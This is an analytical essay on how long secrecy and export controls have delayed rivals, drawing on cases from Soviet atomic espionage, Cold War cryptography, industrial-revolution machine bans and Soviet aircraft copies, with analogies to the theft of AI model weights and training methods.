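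Even with a reactor, Germany would have been a long way from a bomb. Bethe (2000) uses secret recordings of captured German physicists to argue in *The German Uranium Project* that even in 1945 Heisenberg didn't know how to calculate the amount of uranium a bomb needs, and so hadn't been working on one. Germany never came close to finishing a bomb, so it makes little sense to ask how many months the graphite secret added to its delay.

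### What Soviet spies supplied

The Soviet Union did build a bomb, with help from spies, but its physicists could get a long way alone. In spring 1940 Peierls and Otto Frisch calculated one of the central facts about the bomb, that it would need kilograms rather than tons of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. Within little more than a year, before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton made a similar calculation and got 10 kilograms. They started from a paper that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes this in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recorded with the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

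In October 1941 the Soviet agent John Cairncross passed Moscow a secret British report that also concluded a bomb was feasible. The Soviet government did not act on it for almost a year. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British were feeding him false information. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, and Igor Kurchatov took charge of it. Holloway calculates that it still had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945.

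Later reports came from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed the bomb. Historians know of four Soviet spies there: Klaus Fuchs, David Greenglass, Theodore Hall and Oscar Seborer, whom Klehr and Haynes trace in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, told Moscow that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, so the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another, wouldn't work with plutonium. The reaction would start too early and blow the pieces apart. Soviet physicists had no plutonium, so they couldn't have measured the rate of splitting themselves. In June 1945 Fuchs described in detail the American solution, an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides.

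Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his scientists where his information came from. He used it to steer their work and became famous for his scientific intuition. Khariton ran the Soviet weapons laboratory. He and his colleagues checked everything Fuchs had described because they couldn't be sure it was reliable. They had to repeat much of the work, but they knew what answer to expect.

Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. They also had good reason to fear what would happen to them if the first test failed. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the 1949 device as an exact copy, made at Beria's insistence. Holloway thinks it probably wasn't exact, since an exact copy would have been more expensive. Either way, the scientists had a design they knew would work and could put off their own ideas until after the test.

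### Uranium, reactors and industry

The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and two months after Fuchs's description. For most of that time the Soviet project was short of plutonium, which it could make only with uranium and reactors.

Soviet physicists had been short of uranium from the start. *An Early History of Heavy Water* reports that Kurchatov once sent young colleagues to photographic shops in Leningrad to buy uranium nitrate. In August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority, but the country still didn't know where it would get enough uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium.

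Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building their first experimental reactor. In 1946 the Soviets learned of large uranium deposits in their zone of Germany, and later they found more in the Soviet Union. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

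The experimental reactor started up in December 1946, four years after Fermi's. A much larger reactor began to make plutonium in June 1948, and the bomb test followed 14 months later. The Americans thought Kurchatov had been very fast, but he had originally promised a bomb in 1947 and was two years late.

### How much time the spies saved

Holloway believes that stolen secrets cut "months or even years" off the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The people who knew enough to narrow that wide range were arguing over credit. After the Cold War, some former intelligence officers claimed responsibility for the Soviet bomb, which Khariton rejected in *The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993).

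The Soviet Union couldn't have tested a plutonium bomb much before 1949, whatever it knew about design, because it had no plutonium. Without Fuchs, its designers would have had several years to work on a bomb of their own while the reactors were being built, but they might have spent them on a type that couldn't work. The Americans made that mistake, discovered it in 1944, and tested an implosion bomb about a year later. A similar discovery in 1948 or 1949 could have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or more. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than its copy of the American bomb. These dates fit the view that espionage saved no more than about two years in total, although by 1951 the designers had learned a lot from building the copy.

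The first Soviet atomic test came 49 months after the first American one, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). If spies saved the Soviets one year, perfect American security would have lengthened the lead to about 61 months, and if they saved two, to about 73. Even at 73 months, two-thirds of the lead would have come from factors other than stopping the spies.

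The Soviet Union built the hydrogen bomb without much help from spies. Fuchs had reported on early American ideas, but these turned out to be misleading, and Peierls writes that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The United States tested its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller one that worked on a different principle in August 1953, and one similar to the American design in November 1955. This three-year gap was shorter than the gap for the atomic bomb, which spies had helped the Soviet Union build. When it built the hydrogen bomb, it had the reactors, factories and experienced designers that it had lacked in 1945.

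American forecasts of how long the lead would last varied widely. Groves told officials in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw American war research, had estimated three or four years in 1944. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than two months later. Peierls recalls that many soldiers and politicians thought the Soviet Union was too backward to build a bomb soon, while scientists who had met their Soviet colleagues knew better. Groves had also been too confident that he controlled the uranium supply. The people who were most wrong about the lead had underestimated what the Soviet Union could do by itself.

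### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain knew more about the American bomb than any spy could have told it, because its scientists had helped build it, including about two dozen who worked at Los Alamos. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which barred the government from sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries, including Britain. The British government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. William Penney, a Los Alamos veteran, led the design work, and Fuchs helped him until his arrest in 1950. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952.

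| Weapon | First American test | Follower's first test | Months behind | Help from the leader's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet fission bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 49 | Detailed design from spies |
| British fission bomb | July 1945 | October 1952 | 86 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb similar to the American design | November 1952 | November 1955 | 36 | No known useful leak |

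Britain had the most tacit knowledge but took the longest, which isn't what one would expect if knowledge decided the pace. Three cases are too few to separate all the causes, but Britain also started later than the Soviet Union and had much less money and labour. Its scientists had brought home more experience of designing bombs than of building the reactors and chemical plants that produce plutonium.

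The cut-off probably delayed Britain, which had to design and build plants that the Americans already had. But it did not keep the design of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union, which had received it more than a year before the Act.

Ending nuclear cooperation with Britain harmed the alliance. Britain was nearly bankrupt after the war and used scarce money and engineers to repeat American work. The United States lost the benefit of close cooperation with British weapons scientists for over a decade. British leaders also resented the decision, because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed during the war that cooperation would continue. Most members of Congress didn't know about these agreements when they voted to restrict sharing, because the agreements were secret. The two countries restored full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs.

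### The gas centrifuge

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and separating it once took enormous effort. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp on how much easier this had become by the 1960s. Early enrichment had used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. With gas centrifuges, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that made enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

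A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the lighter ones, which contain uranium-235, collect nearer the centre. Each machine separates only a little, so a plant passes the gas through many of them in turn. The basic modern design came from a Soviet project that employed captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, left the Soviet Union in 1956 without any technical papers and rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia, largely from memory. In 1960 the American government classified this research and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify theirs.

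The design leaked again in the 1970s. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, which was producing highly enriched uranium by the early 1980s. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

His theft, the best-known argument for guarding centrifuge designs more closely, was the exception, Kemp (2014) concludes from the history of twenty countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp counts 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and technical resources, which many or most developing countries could now match. Because the technology has stayed much the same while countries' own abilities have grown, he thinks nearly any state could now build a basic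 centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls could stop. MIT News reports that he also finds today's controls wouldn't have prevented past programmes. He recommends working on why states want nuclear weapons and relying less on denying them the technology.

In the delay model, this means that rediscovery is now so quick that preventing leaks adds little delay. Kemp thinks that lack of access to technology did hold countries back until the 1970s and 1980s, so the secrecy that began in 1960 may have been useful for ten or twenty years.

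There is still a good case for supply controls. Kemp counted only countries that tried to build centrifuges, so his count leaves out any that never tried because the task looked too hard. A country that can build a centrifuge also can't necessarily build an enrichment plant quickly. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987 and didn't begin enriching uranium on any scale until 2006. Some of that delay was political, but controls on parts and materials made the work harder. Buying abroad can also expose a secret programme. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme.

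The cases of Iran and Libya don't quite refute Kemp. Both countries had the designs but struggled to use them, and Libya never got a working enrichment plant from them. Guarding the designs better would have helped only if the two countries couldn't have developed their own. Their cases support controlling parts and watching purchases more strongly than they support secrecy. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, doubts that Kemp's article will settle a dispute that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

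### From bomb designs to model weights

A stolen training method is much like Fuchs's reports. The follower has to check it, as Khariton's team did, and then needs chips and engineers to use it, as the Soviet Union needed uranium and reactors. The method is most valuable if it helps the follower avoid a mistake it couldn't yet have discovered on its own, as Fuchs's information about plutonium did.

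Stolen model weights differ from a stolen bomb design because they are the finished product. The Soviet Union was four years from a bomb when it got the design, but a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model almost immediately. The nearest nuclear equivalent would be stealing a finished bomb and being able to copy it for almost nothing. The Soviet delay is therefore no reason to expect stolen weights to take years to matter.

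However, bombs keep their value much longer than AI models. In 1949, a copy of a four-year-old American bomb ended the American monopoly, whereas a four-year-old AI model would be of little use to a Chinese developer today. To preserve its nuclear monopoly, the United States would have had to keep its rival from ever getting a working bomb, but an AI company can gain from protecting a model for just a few months if it has a better one ready by then.

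Advanced chips are also harder to replace than uranium was, because a government can't find them by prospecting. Groves thought he had nearly all the world's uranium, but there was plenty more in the ground, and the Soviet Union found it once Stalin was willing to put hundreds of thousands of people to work.

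## Historical cases: secret mathematics in cryptography

Cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, is a closer match for AI methods than the atomic bomb is, because its secrets are ideas. A country that knew how to design a bomb still needed uranium and reactors, but a rival can discover cryptographic secrets without a factory if it has able people working on the right problems.

For most of the Cold War, few such people worked in the open. The National Security Agency (NSA) protects the American government's communications and intercepts those of other countries. In a classified history from 1981, NSA describes a near-monopoly on the subject in the United States from the early 1950s until about 1970. Its British counterpart is the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Academics later rediscovered some of what the two agencies knew, and the dates of those rediscoveries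 show how long the secrets lasted.

### Public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and governments ran large systems to deliver keys. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ wrote a report on how to avoid sharing a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps secret a second key that decodes it. GCHQ called this non-secret encryption, and it is now known as public-key encryption.

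Ellis showed only that public-key encryption was possible. In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, a variant of the one now called RSA. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard.

In a toy version of RSA, the recipient picks the primes 2 and 11 and publishes their product, 22, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power of 3 to get 64, divides by 22 and sends the remainder, 20. The recipient raises 20 to the power of 7 and divides by 22, which leaves a remainder of 4. Finding the right power, 7, requires knowing the two primes. Anyone can factor 22 into 2 × 11, but nobody has a practical way to factor the product when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

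In 1974 a third GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found another method, closely related to one that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published in 1976. Their paper introduced the world to the idea of public-key encryption. Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work, according to NSA's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. In August 1977 *Scientific American* described RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's alumni magazine, reports that 7,000 people wrote in to request the technical details.

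GCHQ took almost four years to get from the general idea to a practical method, while the academics took about one. Anyone could read Diffie and Hellman's paper, but only people with clearance could read Ellis's report. This is a single comparison, but it fits the objection that secrecy slows the side that practises it.

GCHQ said nothing in public until December 1997, when an account by Ellis appeared online (Blaze, 1997, *secret history of the development of PK crypto*). The early dates therefore come from GCHQ's own papers. The security researcher Ross Anderson questioned the claims, but Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe them.

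### What GCHQ gained

GCHQ seems to have made little use of its lead. In December 1977, almost eight years after his first report, Ellis wrote that people were still considering possible applications. Many of them worried that an attacker could pose as someone else by sending out his own key. The methods were also wasteful. Williamson noted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that his method sent three bits for every bit of message and Cocks's sent two.

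NSA had similar doubts. In its 1981 history, it objected that even the shortest message would need a key of about 1,000 bits, and that a single transmission error would make the whole message unreadable. NSA was "not yet prepared to accept" the technique "as a wave of the future". RSA later protected most encrypted internet traffic.

Both agencies already had secure ways to deliver keys, so they needed the invention less than banks and computer companies did. Secrecy may still have helped them eavesdrop, since foreign governments could not learn the technique from them, but this benefit was probably small too. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of NSA in 1977, later told Corrigan-Gibbs that after the technique became public, foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than he had feared because there was no demand for it.

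### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes in some bits of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables. IBM's design was published in full, but the reasons behind it were not.

One of those reasons was an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encode two messages, *a* and *b*, that differ in a known way. The same key bits, *k*, go into both, so they cancel out when the attacker compares the two:

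*(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b*

Here ⊕ marks where two strings of bits differ. The lookup tables make some differences more likely than others. In one case, only 8 of the 16 possible differences can come out of a table, and one of them comes out a quarter of the time. The attacker can work out the key by following the likely differences through the rounds for a huge number of message pairs.

The IBM team knew this by 1974 and chose the tables to resist it, as team member Coppersmith revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). After discussions with NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret. Explaining them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other codes, and so weakened the American advantage over other countries.

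Outsiders began to find the technique in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon followed with several papers. In their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir write that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack.

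Coppersmith had a stake in this account, because critics had long suspected IBM and NSA of hiding a weakness in DES. But the outsiders' results support him. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, could break a version with 8 rounds in minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 of the full 16 rounds faster than by trying every key. Their later attack on the full version required the target to encrypt more than 100 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing. The critics were closer to the truth about the key's length. NSA had pressed IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56.

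This secret was probably more valuable than GCHQ's, because its holders used it to strengthen DES while designers elsewhere, such as those of FEAL, left their ciphers open to attack. It is not publicly known whether NSA exploited such weaknesses to read foreign messages.

### The change to SHA

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which people use to check that nobody has altered the file. It fails if someone can find two files with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision. In 1993 the American standards institute NIST issued the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), a hash function designed by the NSA that produces 160-bit fingerprints. Finding a collision by trial and error would take about 2^80 attempts.

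Two years later NIST altered one step of the calculation to correct what it called a technical weakness, but did not say what the weakness was. In 1998 the French cryptographers Chabaud and Joux published *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, which described an attack on the original version that needed about 2^61 attempts, roughly half a million times fewer than brute force. The attack gave no advantage against the corrected version, which they took as strong evidence that the change had made SHA safer. The Chinese mathematician Wang Xiaoyun had found a similar attack in 1997. Since NSA gave no details, it isn't certain that any of them found the flaw it had in mind.

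The correction was itself a hint. Anyone could compare the two versions and see where to look, as with a software repair.

### Why one secret lasted so much longer

| Secret | Known in secret | Public discovery | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | 1976 | About 6 years |
| Practical method using prime numbers | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
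| Williamson's method | 1974 | 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Weakness in SHA | 1995 at the latest | 1998 | About 3 years |

The number of outside researchers partly explains this. In 1982 the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson Report). By the time of the SHA change, cryptographers outside NSA were becoming more skilled at mathematics, according to the agency's *Cryptolog 126* (1994). But the field was just as small when academics rediscovered public-key encryption as when they overlooked differential cryptanalysis, so its size can't be the whole explanation.

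Demand probably mattered too. Hellman looked for a way to encrypt messages without sending keys by courier because he could see that businesses were connecting their computers and would need one. Many people also tried to break DES, but IBM had built it to resist differential attacks, so anyone who tried comparing pairs of messages would have had little success to encourage them. FEAL was much easier to break, and several researchers arrived at the technique within a few years of its release.

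A published product therefore isn't always a useful hint. Researchers had the DES tables for over a decade and worked out some of IBM's design rules from them without finding the attack behind those rules. They learned much more from the SHA correction, because it showed which step was at fault. With so few cases, though, it is impossible to say how much each factor contributed.

### NSA's attempts to restrain academics

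In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that it might be breaking the law on arms exports. Inman denied that the NSA was behind the letter. A Stanford lawyer advised Hellman that publication was legal but that a court case would be harder on students than on a professor, so Hellman presented his students' work for them at a conference that October.

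The following year the Patent Office, acting for NSA, imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device from the University of Wisconsin and a voice scrambler by three Seattle engineers. Two NSA departments had objected to the scrambler order. According to an NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, one official argued that it was "too late to try to close the door" because so much of the technology was already public. After protests, the government lifted both orders within months.

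Inman then sought a law like the one on atomic secrets, but it had no chance in Congress. NSA settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent it their papers before publication. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two of them, which it resolved with the researchers. The scheme lasted about a decade and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

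Even an expert censor could fail to foresee that a research project would produce an important idea. The NSA had reviewed and approved the government grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history, the wording of his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat" (Corrigan-Gibbs).

NSA had more success with products. American law treated much encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The government sometimes applied the same rules to scientific talks inside the United States, because foreigners might hear them (National Academies, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, 1996). In 1981 NSA worried less about commercial equipment than about academic papers, partly because export controls covered the equipment. NSA could also influence which encryption methods became national standards, and companies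 hesitated to sell any others.

So the restrictions probably delayed the use of strong encryption more than knowledge of it. The delay affected Americans as well as foreigners, and in the late 1990s the NSA came to support looser export rules (*NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015)). Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would want to know how quickly companies could get encryption to protect their secrets. He pointed to the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs.

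### Secrets that nobody has rediscovered

The table includes only secrets that outsiders eventually found, so it makes secrecy look weaker than it was. After Coppersmith's revelation, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attacks on DES since. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* reports that Coppersmith chose not to answer. NSA may still have techniques from the 1970s that no outsider has found.

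The intervals can also be too long, because they end when someone published, and Soviet cryptographers didn't publish. As of 1981, NSA had never seen an unclassified Soviet document on cryptography. If the Soviets discovered differential cryptanalysis in, say, 1980, the secret protected the United States from its main rival for six years rather than sixteen.

Soviet secrecy did work well for the designs of particular cipher machines. NSA spent tens of millions of dollars and tens of thousands of hours trying to reconstruct them, and the lack of information greatly delayed or prevented its codebreaking. An eavesdropper has to know the exact machine the other side uses, whereas a Chinese AI developer can use any training recipe that works as well as OpenAI's. In this respect an AI method is more like public-key encryption than like a Soviet cipher machine.

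### How long an AI method might last

AI companies employ far more researchers than cryptography had in the 1970s, and many work on the same problems. If each researcher had the same small chance of finding an idea in any month, ten times as many researchers would find it in about a tenth of the time, and a secret that lasted three years in cryptography would last less than four months. This is only an illustration, because researchers who read the same papers can all overlook the same idea, as they did with differential cryptanalysis.

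Demand also makes rediscovery more likely, since every developer wants models that are cheaper to train or better at reasoning. Products on sale provide hints too, and DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model may be a rediscovery that such hints helped. A method that only makes training cheaper could stay secret for longer, because customers see the finished model but not how much computing it took to train.

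Rediscovery also takes more computing power in AI than in cryptography. Biham and Shamir could test an attack on a personal computer, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and testing it on a large one takes many chips. A Chinese developer with fewer chips than its American rivals could have the right idea as early as they do and still need months longer to find out that it works.

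## Historical cases: machines, aircraft, computers and chips

A mathematician who learned one of GCHQ's secrets could have used it the same day, but most technology is harder to copy. A rival who gets a machine, or the drawings for one, still has to build a working copy, which usually requires people who have done it before. Governments have been trying for about three hundred years to keep both the machines and the people from leaving the country.

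### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

In 1719 the British Parliament forbade craftsmen to emigrate to France or any other rival country and set penalties for enticing them. It was mainly worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers. After 1750 the great advances came in textiles, and by 1786 further Acts had banned the export of textile machinery, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods.

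Officials struggled to enforce any of this. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes a letter that a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck wrote to his mother from Boston in January 1817. Customs officers there had asked how he got out of England with his tools without swearing a false oath. They laughed and wrote down his answer, a line from an old satirical poem saying that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

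Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could insure it against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that summarises Jeremy's research. Britain could rarely identify offenders abroad, though an energetic consul in Philadelphia did. He once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants couldn't intercept them.

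France took the most interest in British technology. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuarts, spent several decades collecting samples and tools and recruiting skilled workers for the French government. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes the Acts of Parliament that followed as a response to this kind of recruiting. The history *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* recounts how France continued to bring over key British workers and machines despite these Acts.

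Foreigners wanted the workers because machines and designs were often useless without them. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* makes this point about many countries. The best-known example is Samuel Slater. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill owned by a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered cotton mill of 1771 was the model for the industry. Slater left England secretly in 1789, without drawings. In Rhode Island he met Moses Brown, a merchant who had bought Arkwright-type spinning machines but couldn't get them to work. With the help of local ironworkers, Slater had a mill spinning cotton by December 1790. Two decades later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British mills, memorised what he could about the power loom, and built one at home with a gifted mechanic.

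The United States was thus 19 years behind Britain in water-powered cotton spinning, and Slater needed only about one of those years. The ban probably accounts for six or seven years of the delay at most. America was a colony or at war for much of the period, and American societies tried to recruit British artisans mostly from the 1780s on. If emigration had been legal, someone like Slater might have come soon after the peace of 1783. Jeremy finds that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it.

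One reason, according to the blog post's account of Jeremy's article, was that the know-how moved from individual artisans to small teams of specialists and finally into machine tools, while lawmakers were slow to recognise that blueprints and hardware now mattered more than people. In 1824, after a committee had heard evidence on artisans and machinery, Parliament allowed artisans to emigrate. Reformers thought it unjust to stop workmen from selling their labour where they liked, and the ban was failing to keep them in the country.

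Britain continued to require licences for machinery exports until 1843. Officials commonly licensed machine tools, which foreign workshops could use to build the spinning machines that Britain refused to sell. Engineering firms wanted the export orders, while many textile manufacturers wanted to keep good machines from their competitors. According to Grace's Guide, opponents of the bans also argued that refusing to sell would push other countries to develop their own machines. A second committee examined the ban in 1841, two years before Parliament lifted it.

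### Soviet copies of a bomber, an engine and a computer

Soviet engineers sometimes had far more to work from than an emigrant could carry. In 1944 three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of their day, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet Union kept them. The following year Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 exactly. His team took one apart and then had to get Soviet factories to make about 100,000 different parts. Even the aluminium skin was hard to match, because American mills rolled it to thicknesses in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills used millimetres. The copy first flew in May 1947, four years and eight months after the first B-29.

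In 1946 the British government let Rolls-Royce sell the Soviet Union a few dozen jet engines, including the Nene, which was much more powerful than anything Soviet designers had working. Soviet engineers copied the Nene without a licence and later raised its thrust by about a fifth. The MiG-15 fighter first flew with a Nene in December 1947, three months after the first flight of its American counterpart, the F-86. In 1951 MiG-15s inflicted such heavy losses over Korea that American B-29s, a bomber the Soviet Union had also copied, had to stop bombing by day.

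Tupolev and the engine designers had been building aircraft for decades and used what they learned from the copies in their own designs, so the Soviet aircraft industry didn't become dependent on copying. But copying didn't put it ahead. The first American jet bomber of the next generation, the B-47, flew in December 1947, and Tupolev's own Tu-16 followed four years and four months later, in April 1952. The gap had been almost the same for the copied bomber. For engines, the purchase probably saved a few years at a time when the leaders had only just begun.

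The Soviet Union had less success with computers. In 1964 IBM announced its System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to build a compatible family with its Eastern European allies, including East Germany, whose spies were good at getting hold of Western computer technology. It wanted machines that could run the huge library of programs already written for IBM's. Sergei Lebedev, the leading Soviet computer designer, opposed the decision. He had designed a fast computer, the BESM-6, which had just gone into production.

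The first copies came out around 1972, about eight years after IBM's announcement. IBM had by then announced System/370, in 1970, and the Soviet-bloc machines modelled on it appeared in the late 1970s, again seven or eight years later. The lag stayed about the same because the Soviet engineers had to wait for each new design, obtain it, understand it and then make it with worse components.

Poor components and slow factories held back Soviet computers of original design as well as copies, so Lebedev's approach might not have done better than copying. But copying tied the follower's timetable to the leader's. A developer that takes its whole design from someone else can shorten the delay by copying faster, but can't get rid of it.

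### CoCom and the propeller machines

From 1949, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, met in Paris to agree on lists of goods that its members wouldn't sell to communist countries. Its members were Japan and most NATO countries, and Australia joined later. Any member could block an exception to the lists, but CoCom had no treaty and no inspectors. Each government enforced the lists on its own companies as strictly as it chose.

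In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. The Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The export papers described a much simpler machine that was legal to sell. An employee of the Japanese trading company involved reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials. It prosecuted only after heavy American pressure, in 1987. That year, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol.

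Better propellers make a submarine quieter and so harder to find. The spy ring run by the naval officer John Walker gave the Soviet Union some information about how the Americans made theirs. But according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the Soviet Union couldn't use it because its milling machines weren't accurate enough. Two companies from countries allied with the United States sold it more accurate ones. How much the sale mattered is still disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before these machines were in use, and other Western European companies had sold similar ones earlier.

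An embargo on tools therefore protected a secret even after it had leaked, as long as every capable supplier took part. The United States has the same difficulty getting every supplier to take part today. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allies to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. If they refused, Washington could restrict foreign machines that contain American technology. The limits could extend to repairing machines that China already has. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reports that the European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, responded in November 2026 that such controls must be agreed among allies, not imposed on them.

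### Battleships, stealth fighters and complexity

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two Italian political scientists, argue that the United States has kept its lead in advanced weapons, even though China has stolen many of their designs, because growing complexity has removed most of the advantage of being a follower. Many scholars had assumed that followers could skip the leader's research, avoid its mistakes and put the savings into doing better, and Gilli and Gilli think this used to be true.

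They argue that a country copying a weapon needs laboratories, factories, test equipment and experienced staff to use what it obtains. They call this absorptive capacity. The country must also acquire the leader's know-how while the weapon is still up to date. Around 1900 a great power could meet both conditions. A country that made bicycles and sewing machines could make cars with much the same tools, carmakers could move into aircraft, and one inventor could understand a whole design.

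A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 had 1.7 million and the F-35 had 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with each other in more ways, and engineers find most of these problems only by building and testing. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a defector could pass on only a small part of the team's knowledge.

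Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to recreate a material for its nuclear warheads, because few records had survived and almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. A study estimated that resuming production of the F-22 six years after the line had closed would cost $10 billion.

The article tests the argument on two rising powers. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought in 1906, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made every older one out of date. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had resisted bigger and more expensive battleships. The German navy had heard of the new concept in 1903 and ignored it for two years. Germany still caught up within three to five years. Its companies were making turbines as good as British ones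 by 1910 or 1911, and six inches of Krupp armour gave about as much protection as eight inches of one British maker's armour. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45 per cent of their shells and the Germans with 2.3 per cent.

China had much more help. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999, bought Russian fighters, and hired engineers from Western companies. It began work on its own stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22. The J-20 took about twenty years to develop, as did the F-22.

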